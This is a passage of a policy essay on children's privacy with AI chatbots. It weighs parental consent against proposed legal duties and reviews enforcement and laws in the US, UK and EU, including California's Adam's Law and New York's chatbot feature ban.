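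*DiffAudit* (Figueira et al., 2024) compared how six popular services, including TikTok, Roblox and Duolingo, handled data from users who signed up as children, teenagers and adults. It found services collecting and sharing data before users gave their age or agreed to anything. The study is small, but it covers general-audience services, which resemble chatbots more than colouring apps do.

These methods would miss much of what matters with a chatbot. A researcher can record a phone sending a child's message to the company's servers, which is necessary for the chatbot to answer. But only the company and an investigator with legal powers can examine the systems that would show whether the company then trains a model on the message, or keeps it after a parent asks for deletion.

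### Enforcement against AI chatbots

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children, how they enforced age limits, what they told parents, and how they used or shared personal information from conversations. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law.

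The answers could give the FTC information that no outside audit can obtain, but studies of this kind are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, when the 11-year-old with the fractions homework would be old enough to accept the terms herself. The FTC can use what it learns to open investigations before then.

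In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, over alleged risks to young users. The commission did not publish the complaint, so the public could not tell whether children's data were part of it.

States have been more willing to sue. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, whose later bankruptcy put its users' conversations up for sale. Attorney General Russell Coleman accused the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm, and sued under both the state's consumer protection law and its new data protection law. The data protection law requires consent, obtained by COPPA's method, to process a known child's data. The consumer protection claims do not depend on consent, because a company can sell an unsafe product to a child whose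 parent consented.

Industry bodies also review AI products. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, a US self-regulatory programme, reviewed Buddy AI, an app in which an animated character teaches young children English by talking with them. Such a review can be much quicker than a lawsuit and can cover small companies that the FTC might never reach. But the programme can only recommend changes and, if a company refuses to make them, refer it to the authorities. It cannot impose a penalty or order a company to destroy a model.

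Italy's data protection authority acted faster against Replika, a companion app made by the US company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no effective way to keep children out. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million after finding that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing the data and still lacked adequate age checks. The 2023 order protected children while the authority was still determining which rules Luka had broken.

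### Whether consent works when regulators enforce it

The record can support a defence of parental consent, because the rule has not been properly tested. The FTC has usually brought only a few COPPA cases a year, the penalties have been small relative to the companies' revenue, and many of the companies did not ask parents at all. Enforcement also changed some companies' behaviour. TikTok closed the login loophole and later required birth dates from users who had avoided giving one. Epic had to let parents decide whether children under 13 could use voice and text chat, which is a narrow question that parents can realistically answer.

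But when enforcement threatened to make them get parental consent, most of the large companies moved to exclude children or collect less from them instead of asking more parents. YouTube stopped personalising advertisements on children's videos for everyone. Meta agreed to find and remove under-13s, and TikTok gave children who admitted their age a restricted app without notifying their parents. Excluding children from a chatbot would remove the privacy risk, but also the homework help.

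Orders that set a specific duty were easier for outsiders to check. A reporter can open a child's Fortnite account and see whether voice chat is off, but cannot see whether the person who clicked "agree" was the child's parent. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney went further in 2024, when they barred NGL, an anonymous messaging app, from serving anyone under 18. That rule depends on age checks rather than consent.

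Legal duties can fail too. TikTok's 2019 order required it to destroy children's data, but the government alleged that the company kept collecting and storing such data for years. If that is right, the order lacked an outsider who could inspect TikTok's systems and act on the findings. It relied largely on the company's own reports and records, while the Meta judgment provides for an independent auditor. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the auditor's first real test will come in early 2027.

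## Duties proposed in place of consent

Meta's auditor will check particular features, such as age checks and time limits. A wider question is how a company should treat what a child confides to its chatbot. Legal scholars have proposed duties for companies, mostly borrowed from relationships in which one person has to trust another. Under any of these duties, a company would have to be able to justify what it does with a child's data even if a parent had clicked "I agree".

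### Information fiduciaries and the duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone the law expects to look after something valuable for another person, as a trustee looks after an orphan's inheritance. Fiduciaries must act with care, and they may not use the property against its owner or for their own gain. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that the same rules should apply to online services that people have to trust with sensitive information. He pointed out that doctors, lawyers and accountants already work under such rules, and that clients can sue if they break them. Under his proposal, a company could not use the information against its users, even if its terms never promised not to.

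The proposal also has a constitutional purpose. American companies can argue that the First Amendment protects collecting and sharing data as speech. But a doctor has no free-speech right to reveal a patient's secrets, though a stranger might, so Balkin reasons that governments could similarly restrict what information fiduciaries do with users' data. Courts might also require police to get a warrant for this data, which would ease Bala's worry about recordings from driverless taxis.

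In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, Balkin (2018) argued that digital companies should meet a lower standard than doctors, for three reasons: many online services depend on making money from personal data, search and social media companies want people to express themselves publicly, and people don't expect an internet provider to look after their health. In his view, these companies' main duty is not to act like "con artists", who win people's trust to get their information and then betray them. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, illustrated the limit in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018). Companies could still show dog owners advertisements for dog food, but could not use what they knew about people to target them with payday loans.

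Balkin's three reasons apply better to a search engine than to a companion app. An app that presents a character as a therapist and promises a child secrecy gives her reason to expect something like a doctor's confidentiality. Balkin (2020) later proposed duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty that would also bind anyone who received the data. Under that proposal, a buyer of Character.AI's conversations would take on the seller's duties.

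The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed the duty of loyalty furthest. They would bar a company from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. Loyalty can mean obedience, as when a lawyer follows a client's instructions despite thinking them unwise, or it can mean protecting someone's interests against their wishes, as when a trustee refuses to buy a teenager a sports car. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's kind, because few people understand data processing well enough to give useful instructions.

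Their proposed duty would arise when a company invites people's trust, controls what they see and what happens to their data, and gains power over them because they have exposed themselves. It would extend only as far as that exposure, so a company offering a fractions tutor would not have to supervise a pupil's diet. In written answers to US senators, Hartzog (2023) argued that lawmakers should demand more loyalty, care and confidentiality the more exposed people are to language models. By that measure, an operator owes more to an 11-year-old who confides in a companion app than to an adult who asks it for a recipe.

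### Solove's four duties

Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), keeps consent but limits what it can authorise. He argues that most agreement to data collection is neither real consent nor a clear refusal, and he calls it "murky". It should give a company only "a very restricted and weak license to use data", subject to four duties:

- **Obtaining consent appropriately:** The method must be more demanding when the risk is higher, and the company may not use trickery.
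- **Respecting reasonable expectations:** Consent does not cover uses that people would not reasonably expect.
- **Loyalty:** The company must put people's interests before its own.
- **Avoiding unreasonable risk:** Consent is invalid if the use creates an unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society.

Solove uses AI training as an example. Under many privacy laws, a company that wants to train on its users' data can add a statement to its notice or ask people to accept a new disclosure. Under his approach, neither step would be enough if people would not reasonably expect the training.

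He compares the limit on risk to food law, which lets shoppers buy unhealthy food but not tainted food. A parent could therefore accept a chatbot that sometimes gives poor advice, but her consent would not allow the operator to sell a list of distressed children.

### Norms of context and the child's best interests

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people share it. Her theory, contextual integrity, describes a flow by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it passes. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. A flow that breaks these norms is presumed wrong, although a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Chatbots are hard to judge this way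 because people have not settled which norms apply to them, and a child may treat one as a tutor, a friend or a diary.

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes children's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions that affect them by courts, public authorities, legislatures and welfare institutions. The UN committee that monitors the convention treats this partly as a rule of procedure, so decision-makers must assess the effects on children and explain how they weighed those effects. The convention binds governments, which can impose a similar duty on companies, as Brazil did in the law its regulator applied to Meta.

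The proposals also differ in how someone could prove a breach and in what consent could still do.

| Proposal | Who owes what to whom | What would show a breach | What consent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information fiduciary | A trusted company owes its users care, confidentiality and loyalty | Use or disclosure against a user's interests | Perhaps permit some disclosures; Balkin left this open in 2014 |
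| Duty of loyalty | A company that invites trust owes those users loyalty to their best interests | A conflict of interest, after which the company may have to prove the practice was fair | It cannot waive the duty |
| Murky consent | A company that relies on consent owes four duties to the people whose data it uses | Trickery, disloyalty, an unexpected use or an unreasonable risk | Permit uses that respect all four duties |
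| Contextual integrity | Anyone who passes on information should respect the norms under which people shared it | Evidence of the norm and an unjustified departure from it | Serve as one of several acceptable terms |
| Best interests | Governments, and companies they bind, must give weight to children's interests | A missing or careless assessment, or a decision that harms children without good reason | Count as evidence of what the family wants |

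### The girl's message under the proposed duties

The operator of a homework chatbot might store what a girl wrote about her mother going into hospital on Monday, use it to personalise the chatbot, train a model on it or tell a parent.

Remembering is fairly easy to defend, because the girl may want to find the conversation again or be glad if the chatbot later asks about her mother. Balkin's duty would let the operator keep the information as long as it did not use it against her. Loyalty to her best interests is stricter, since a homework tool doesn't need a permanent note about a hospital to teach fractions. If she had turned to a companion app for comfort, the same duty might be a reason to remember. Under contextual integrity, the answer depends partly on her mother, whose illness it is. Her mother might not mind her telling a friend, but would hardly expect a company to keep a record.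 The best compromise is probably to leave the conversation in the girl's history but keep the illness out of the chatbot's memory unless she asks it to remember.

Whether the operator may personalise depends mainly on who benefits. If the girl types that she can't concentrate, a gentle reply that takes the hospital visit into account helps her. A notification on Monday evening, timed for when she is likely to be alone and to answer, benefits the operator. All five approaches would weigh against that notification, but they differ more over advertising. An advertisement for get-well cards, like the one for dog food, would probably pass Zittrain's test. It would probably breach Richards and Hartzog's duty, because the operator would be making money from a child's worry about her mother.

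The duties differ most on training. One remark in a very large training set is unlikely to harm the girl, so an operator could argue that training on it satisfies Balkin's lighter duty because it does not work against her. Under the stricter duty of loyalty, training raises a conflict of interest, because the operator gains a better product and the girl gains little. Richards and Hartzog would let lawmakers presume that such a practice is disloyal unless the operator proves otherwise. The operator would have a better case for using the message to test a safety filter. Under a best-interests rule like Brazil's, the operator would have to explain how the training benefits children.

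Solove's expectations test would also count against training on conversations today, since few 11-year-olds expect it. But if every chatbot company did it for ten years, families might come to expect it, and a breach would be harder to prove. Solove partly guards against this by basing reasonable expectations on an idealised account of social norms, not on what people actually predict. Nissenbaum also asks whether a common practice is justified. Under either approach, though, a court would have to be willing to find that a whole industry was behaving unreasonably.

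The duties conflict over whether to tell a parent. The girl has not mentioned any danger, so a duty of confidentiality would keep the conversation private. But COPPA gives parents a right of review, so an operator that knew her age could not honestly promise her secrecy. Her mother also has an interest because the log includes details of the mother's illness. If the girl wrote a week later that she did not want to be alive, the duty of care would favour telling an adult, because keeping her secret could put her life at risk.

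Doctors who treat teenagers face the same problem and often keep confidences unless there is serious danger. An operator could follow their example by encouraging the girl to talk to her mother or a teacher and alerting an adult only if the risk is serious, usually after telling her. Citron and Waldman oppose laws requiring companies to give parents access to children's social media accounts, and describe a Vermont bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required services to tell children before their parents tracked their location. If the girl is afraid of a parent, the alert should go to someone else, which the operator would need to arrange in advance.

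These duties give uneven protection to people who do not use the chatbot. Balkin's fiduciary duty depends on a relationship with a user, so it would not cover the girl's mother, the classmate whose eating disorder a friend describes, or the children whose photographs LAION linked to. For strangers, Balkin proposes algorithmic nuisance, modelled on the law of pollution. Companies that use algorithms to classify people would have to bear the costs they impose on those people, such as a lost job or loan. That could help the mother if a guess about her health reached an insurer, but it would not stop the operator from storing the information. Nissenbaum's theory covers the mother directly because it treats the person described as part of every information flow.

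### Shareholders and the business model

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, is the best-known case against Balkin's proposal. Using Facebook as their main example, Khan and Pozen argued that directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. The proposal would therefore divide directors' loyalties, because what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders.

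Andrew Tuch, a professor of corporate law, replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that company law already resolves this conflict. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, requires directors to act within the law, and directors who deliberately make a company break its obligations can be liable even if the breach was profitable. Financial companies owe similar duties to their clients, and Tuch found no court or policymaker in that industry who had identified the problem Khan and Pozen describe. His reply is convincing because a duty to users would limit how a company may make money, as food safety law does, and shareholders have no right to profits from breaking it.

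The objection about the business model is stronger. Khan and Pozen point out that advertisers are Facebook's only paying customers, so the company has little economic reason to put users first, and that Balkin does not propose to end behavioural advertising. They fear that the word "fiduciary" would make the industry look more trustworthy than it is and discourage lawmakers from passing stronger rules. Tuch answers that self-interest is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. He leaves open whether the duties would disrupt companies' business models, and says advocates need to specify more precisely what the duties require. If a duty let an operator train on a child's conversations because no single child could prove harm, it would confirm Khan and Pozen's fear. A strict ban on conflicts of interest would be much harder to reconcile with current practice.

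Khan and Pozen also distinguish Facebook from a doctor, who needs sensitive information to treat a patient. Facebook does not need most of the data it collects to connect people, so giving up those data is a condition it has chosen to impose on users. A chatbot is more like the doctor because it cannot answer the girl without receiving her message. But it can answer her without later training on the message, so by Khan and Pozen's reasoning the training is also a condition the company has chosen to impose.

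### Vague standards and family choice

Another common objection is that "best interests" is too vague to guide a company. Family judges apply the phrase in custody disputes after hearing evidence about one child, but a company makes one design for millions. The company could also claim that nearly anything it does helps children, for example that training on their chats pays for a free tutor for families who cannot afford one.

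Richards and Hartzog answer that trust law has the same difficulty and deals with it by supplementing broad duties with specific rules. Lawmakers could also presume that certain practices are disloyal and make the company justify them. Solove even considers uncertainty an advantage. He wants companies to use data as cautiously as if they were "walking a minefield", and he warns regulators not to defer to companies' views of what is reasonable. But companies will be cautious only if they expect someone to check, and COPPA's enforcement record has given most of them little reason to expect that.

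Another objection is that duties override families' choices. A father may be happy for a company to train on his son's chats in return for a free service, and a 16-year-old may want hers to help researchers build a better safety filter. A complete ban on such training would overrule both of them. The best reply is that the duties can be limited to uses where the company's interests conflict with the child's, and families lose little if the law takes those decisions away. Families would still decide whether a child uses a chatbot and what she discusses with it. Lawmakers could also still allow research that helps children. US rules for federally funded medical research generally require an independent board to approve a study before researchers ask parents for permission and children who are old enough for their agreement. Consent works better in that system because the board has already rejected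 studies with unacceptable risks.

Families also exercise less choice than the objection assumes. Citron and Waldman report that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's supervision tool when the app had 60 million daily users under 18. Even if each of those parents supervised two children, the company's default settings would have governed more than 99% of its young users. Some teenagers have asked legislators for more protective defaults, including a Maryland high-school student who called for "higher privacy settings by default". Teenagers who testify are not a representative sample, but they show that some teenagers do not see such rules as an insult to their independence.

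### Excluding children and the cost to small companies

If serving children exposes a company to lawsuits, the company may exclude them, as Facebook and most chatbot companies did in response to COPPA. A broad duty of care might further encourage this, because an operator could not predict what a court would hold it responsible for after a suicide. A ban on training would encourage exclusion less, because the operator could still serve children and would only have to leave their conversations out of the training data.

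If operators also owed a duty of loyalty to adults, they would have even less to gain by excluding children, and a girl who had lied about her age would still have basic protection. Rules that apply only to known children would not protect her. Under a duty of loyalty, the operator might owe her more if it knew her age, but it could not exploit her mother's illness in either case.

Small companies have more reason to object to assessments than to simple prohibitions. If an assessment of children's best interests costs $50,000, that is $25 per child for a tutoring app with 2,000 users, but one cent per child for a service with five million. A rule that memory must be off by default would cost small developers much less, because they would not have to store the data. Lawmakers could publish standard assessments for common products or reserve the most demanding duties for the largest companies,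 an option Richards and Hartzog consider.

A small company should still have basic duties. Balkin argued in 2014 that fiduciary status should depend on the kind of service and the trust it invites, not on the company's size. A talking toy with 2,000 owners can record very private conversations. A toymaker that sends them to an AI company may have no practical way to check what happens to them. The AI company should then have its own duty to the children, as Balkin's idea that duties follow the data suggests.

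### Open standards and bright-line rules

Lawmakers can write duties of loyalty and care as open standards, which a regulator or court applies to each case, or as rules that leave less to judgment. *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, an undated article from the LPE Project, a legal scholars' website, argues that Balkin's theory is most useful as a framework for legislation, and notes that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law. Some legislatures have since enacted duties of both kinds, and companies have challenged several of them in court.

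Three rules would address most of the problems with children's chats.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it could wrongly block | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on children's chats | Use of a child's confidences to build products | Better safety filters and speech recognition for children | Only by inspecting the company's training records |
| Memory off unless the user or a parent turns it on | Profiles that build up without anyone choosing them | Tutoring that continues from last week's mistake, until someone turns memory on | By opening a test account |
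| Deletion by a fixed date | Old chats reaching new models, buyers or thieves | Evidence that a family or investigator needs | By auditing the company's databases and backups |

A regulator can prove a breach of such rules more easily. A simple calculation shows why that matters:

expected penalty = chance of investigation × chance of proving a breach × size of penalty

Suppose training on children's chats is worth $10 million to a company, the penalty is $100 million and the chance of an investigation is 15%. If a clear ban gives the regulator a 90% chance of winning, the expected penalty is $13.5 million and the training is unprofitable. If the regulator must instead argue that the training was disloyal and has only a 50% chance of winning, the expected penalty falls to $7.5 million and the training is profitable. These invented figures show that the same penalty can deter a company under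 a clear rule but not under a standard such as loyalty. A clear rule helps less with training than with memory, because outsiders can't easily see what a company has used for training. A training ban would also need record-keeping duties and inspections.

Open-ended standards, such as a duty of loyalty, deal with evasion and change better than specific rules do. If a rule banned a company from training on children's chats, the company could have one model summarise the chats and then train another on the summaries. Unless the ban also covered data derived from the chats, the company could argue that it had complied, but it would struggle to defend the practice as loyal. Rules also become outdated, as COPPA's awkward fit with inferred data shows.

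Rules suit uses that benefit the company much more than the child, such as training a general chatbot on her conversations. Standards suit questions whose answer depends on the child, such as whether a chatbot should remember her mother's illness or when it should alert an adult. For uses that might help children but carry risks, such as building a safety filter, a presumption against use could combine the two. The company would have to persuade an independent board before using the data, and the regulator could prove a breach by showing that the company had not sought the board's approval.

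## Duties already in law and how they have fared

Legislators and regulators have already imposed several such rules. The oldest in the United States are two limits in the COPPA rule that apply even when a parent has agreed to everything in the notice.

### COPPA's limits on collection and storage

COPPA bars operators from requiring more data than is necessary for an activity, so a maths game cannot demand a photograph even if a parent would agree. When the FTC asked for comments on the rule in 2024, nobody disputed that this limit applies regardless of parental consent.

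How much this protects a child depends on what counts as the "activity". An operator can justify asking for very little if the activity is one fractions quiz, but almost any personal question can look necessary if it is a whole companion app marketed as getting to know the child. The FTC considered defining the word to cover both single features and entire services, but dropped the idea in 2025 because commenters had raised too many doubts. The wording also fits chatbots badly, because a chatbot that asks a child every evening how she feels, but lets her ignore the question, has not made her answer a condition of using it.

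The other limit is the 2025 ban on indefinite storage, which requires operators to publish a deadline for deletion. Epic Games and an industry-backed think tank asked for exceptions, such as letting a game keep a child's scores and communications permanently. The FTC refused. It also rejected a proposal from the privacy group EPIC to let operators keep data only as long as was necessary and proportionate to provide the service the child or parent had requested.

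Operators therefore have to set a limit but largely choose it themselves. The FTC accepts that the period may run from the child's last use of the service. If a policy allows two years after last use, and a girl uses a chatbot from age 9 to 13, the operator can keep her earliest messages until she is 15. The rule is so recent that there is little evidence yet of what the policies have changed, but the FTC can at least check whether operators keep to the limits they set.

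### Memory under Adam's Law

California's Adam's Law goes much further. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) protects everyone under 18 and covers companion chatbots, which Californian law defines by their capacity to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A general-purpose chatbot that a child can treat as a friend probably meets that definition. Customer-service bots and video game characters do not, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), which analyzes an earlier draft.

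An operator must either establish users' ages, mainly through California's age signal, or give everybody the protections it owes to children. A child's account then starts with four settings:

- persistent memory is off;
- push notifications are off;
- one session can last at most an hour;
- total use of the operator's companion chatbots can reach at most two hours a day.

Only a parent with an account linked to the child's can change these settings, so they stay as they are if no parent has linked one.

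The law defines persistent memory as a chatbot's "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations", so the chatbot could not use the 11-year-old's Monday message about her mother when it answered her on Tuesday. The definition excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, keep a device working or "enable user preferences", including educational settings. A tutor could probably remember that a pupil wants larger text or fifth-grade problems. An operator might try to stretch "preferences" to cover a note that she likes to be comforted when she is worried about her mother.

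The law is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Stored conversations that the teenager can choose to continue do not count as memory, as long as the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile. By implication they do count for younger children, so an 11-year-old could continue an old conversation only with a parent's permission. The law also appears to let operators turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to high-risk subjects. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule that memory starts off.

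Turning off a chatbot's memory does not delete the stored conversations. Early drafts of the bill, published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, would have made chatbots delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented to memory. Another draft would instead have required every child's conversations to be kept for as long as the chatbot was on the market plus ten years. The final law has neither rule. It requires operators to keep conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, but only after a child has died or seriously harmed herself, or after the operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat. It sets no maximum retention period.

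The parental override brings back consent in a better form than COPPA's, because the parent answers one narrow question and the child keeps the protection if nobody answers. But the child has no say in the parent's choice, and the law does not specify how an operator should check that the linked adult is the child's parent, so an older cousin could give the consent. Operators must also promote their parental controls through reminders and tutorials. Those controls include the switch that turns memory on, so an operator that profits from memory would have a legal reason to keep mentioning it.

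### Whether Adam's Law permits training

Section 21813 of the law restricts what operators do with children's data, and it never mentions training. It forbids them to sell personal information that they gathered from a child through the chatbot. It also forbids them to use or share that information beyond what is necessary for three purposes, unless the law authorises the use elsewhere:

- to provide or maintain a product or service that the child requested;
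- to protect "user safety, security, or service integrity";
- to comply with the law or defend legal claims.

An operator can answer the girl's messages without training its next model on them, so the section, on the ordinary meaning of "necessary", bans using her conversations to train a general chatbot. The operator's best counterargument is that it must train on them to "maintain" the chatbot, because a chatbot that never improves soon becomes obsolete. But the operator could improve it with other data, including adults' conversations. Training a safety filter is easier to defend because protecting users is a permitted purpose, although the operator would still have to show that it needed real children's messages.

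The parental controls in Adam's Law cover memory, notifications and time, but nothing in the law lets a parent agree to training, so a parent probably can't waive the limit on it. No court has yet interpreted the law, and the legislature could have been clearer. An earlier chatbot bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have expressly banned knowingly or recklessly processing a child's personal information to train certain AI products, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064*. The first version of Adam's Law would have barred every use of a child's data that the law did not expressly authorise.

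One gap is that California does not treat properly de-identified data as personal information, so an operator could strip the names from children's chats and argue that the section no longer applies. The operator would have to show that nobody could reasonably link the text to a particular child, which is difficult when the conversation itself can identify the child. Since 2025, California's definition has also covered AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information, so a model that had memorised a child's name and school would itself contain her data.

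The ban on sales may not stop a transfer like Character.AI's. California's general privacy law does not treat the transfer of personal data to the buyer of a bankrupt business as a sale, and a court might read Adam's Law the same way. The restriction on sharing might still apply. The data rules also do not bind an operator that bars children altogether, so they do not protect a child who gets in with an adult's age signal.

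Enforcement is also weaker for training than for memory. A child who suffers actual harm, or her parent, can sue over the default settings, but only public prosecutors can enforce the data rules. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation affecting 100,000 Californian children could bring a penalty of up to $1.5 billion.

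Independent audits could help prosecutors find violations. An auditor must check whether the operator has followed its policies on default settings and data use, and must sign the report under penalty of perjury. The operator chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The operator must publish a high-level summary and send a fuller one to the attorney general, who can obtain the report itself only for cause. The auditor has a right to the necessary documentation, but that might not reveal what went into a training set.

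The first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 1 January 2029, and operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. A business group had complained that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. But the threshold probably exempts most companion apps, including any from a company the size of Character.AI. These are the apps children are most likely to confide in.

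### New York's twelve-hour limit

New York chose a stricter rule on memory. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bars operators from offering minors a chatbot with any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. One of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), is using information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The law has no parental override, and it voids any contract term that tries to waive liability.

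The ban also protects users whose age the operator has not checked. Until the attorney general issues rules, an operator may accept a user's own statement of age only if she says she is a minor. Children can therefore no longer get around the ban by entering a false birth date, which is how most of them reach adult chatbots. Adults, however, have to prove their age before a chatbot may remember that they are ill. An operator must offer at least one way to do so that does not rely on a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and it must delete the age data immediately.

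The rule can block helpful uses of old information. A girl who tells an AI tutor on Monday that she has dyslexia would have to tell it again on Tuesday. The list of banned features has no exception for safety, so an operator may not know whether its chatbot can consider that a child talked about self-harm last week. New York limits only how the chatbot uses old information, so the operator can still store it.

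Another New York law, the Child Data Protection Act, governs training. It bars websites from using the personal data of under-18s unless the use is strictly necessary or the website has informed consent (Gov. Kathy Hochul's Office, *Governor signs legislation to restrict addictive social media*, 2024). A company may use the data for internal operations without asking, but the Act does not count research and development as internal operations. An operator that wants to train on a 15-year-old's chats therefore probably needs her consent. New York thus relies on consent for training and a fixed duty for memory, while California does roughly the reverse.

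Only the attorney general can enforce the chatbot law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them, which puts the FTC's model deletion remedy into a statute. The draft that the New York State Senate (2026) introduced in January would also have let injured users sue for punitive damages. The Associated Press (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*) and the privacy professionals' association IAPP (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) reported that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave June instead.

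Other states have mostly legislated about what chatbots say, not what companies do with children's data. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the US consumer group Public Citizen, had 83 entries in May 2026. It classed six as taking a "data privacy approach", and twelve more would have let parental consent override the protections. None of these 18 had become law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), a few bills, in states including Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont, would restrict training on minors' data.

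### The UK Children's Code

Britain has the longest record with duties of this kind. Its Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, has applied since September 2021 to online services that under-18s are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, wrote it to explain what general data protection law requires when the user is a child. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account, though breaking it is not in itself an offence.

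The Code has 15 standards, beginning with the child's best interests. Companies should collect and keep only the minimum data needed for the parts of a service that a child is "actively and knowingly engaged" in. Children should get separate choices about anything more, including data collected to improve or personalise the service. Under this standard, a chatbot company should not treat training its models on a child's chats as part of helping with homework. Profiling must be off by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for it, and a memory that accumulates facts about a child's moods or family looks like profiling. But in both cases the child may be able to switch the feature on herself, so the Code restricts the defaults more than it restricts what a company may do once she agrees.

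Companies changed their products as the Code took effect. In the summer of 2021, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s in several countries, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. Steve Wood (2024), in *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives*, counted 128 changes affecting children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. Forty-two of them came in 2021, the most in any year.

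A third of the changes came in one of the eight years, which is hard to put down to chance, and several of the changes closely matched the Code's standards. But the count relies on companies' own announcements, and it treats a minor new setting the same as a change that affects millions of accounts. It also cannot separate the Code's effect from that of other pressures, such as hearings in the US Congress and new European legislation. Wood was a deputy commissioner at the ICO when it developed the Code, so he knew it unusually well and had some interest in its success.

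The ICO has found that many services still fall short. In August 2024 it reported on 34 social media and video platforms after its staff posed as children to test their sign-up processes. It asked 11 of the platforms to explain their default settings, their use of location data or their age checks.

The ICO's one prominent chatbot case was less decisive. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, particularly to 13- to 17-year-olds, and warned that it might order Snap to stop offering the chatbot in Britain. Snap revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted it and closed the case. The duty made Snap examine the risks to children after it had already launched My AI, but set no limit on how long the chatbot could retain what they told it.

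### European Union rules on training

For training, most companies rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which does not require consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how this works for AI in *Opinion 28/2024*, published in December 2024. A company has to pass three tests:

1. It has a lawful, specific and real interest, such as developing a chatbot.
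2. It needs the data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way of achieving it.
3. People's interests and rights do not outweigh its own, considering what they would reasonably expect.

Under the GDPR, the third test needs particular care when the person is a child. An operator that wanted to train on the girl's messages would probably pass the first test. It would struggle with the second, because it could use adults' conversations instead, and with the third, because few 11-year-olds expect their messages to be used for training. The sentence about her mother would need an additional justification because it contains health data. Her mother's explicit consent would be one, but nobody has asked her. The Board did not examine that rule in its opinion.

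In the same opinion, the Board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a finished model contains personal data, although developers often argue that models contain only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully and personal data remain in it, a regulator may restrict its use, order retraining or have it erased. The opinion guides national regulators but does not impose orders on companies.

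These rules seem to have influenced Meta. The company postponed AI training in the EU in 2024 after Ireland's regulator intervened. When it resumed in 2025, it said it would use adults' public posts and people's conversations with its AI, but not the public posts of under-18s. The exclusion does not cover photographs of a child that her parents post publicly, because those come from adults' accounts.

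The rule most relevant to AI memory is the GDPR's requirement of data protection by default. A company's default settings may process only the data needed for each specific purpose and store them only as long as that purpose requires. Ireland's regulator has enforced the rule, fining Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly for making children's accounts public by default. Neither case concerned a chatbot, but a companion app that remembers everything a child confides unless she finds the right setting could face the same objection.

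The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, even if the minor or a parent has consented. But the Act has no rule on training AI models on chats. Its definition of a platform covers services that spread users' content to the public, so a chatbot inside Instagram is easier to bring under the Act than a separate companion app in which each child talks alone with the chatbot.

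### The orders against Replika and Meta

Italy and Brazil have applied general data protection law to AI products. In its 2023 order against the companion app Replika, Italy's regulator rejected the argument that the app's developer, Luka, could process children's data because it needed the data to perform its contract with the user. Children cannot make such contracts under Italian law, so accepting the terms gave Luka no legal basis for processing their data. The regulator suspended the order a few months later on conditions that included better notices and age checks.

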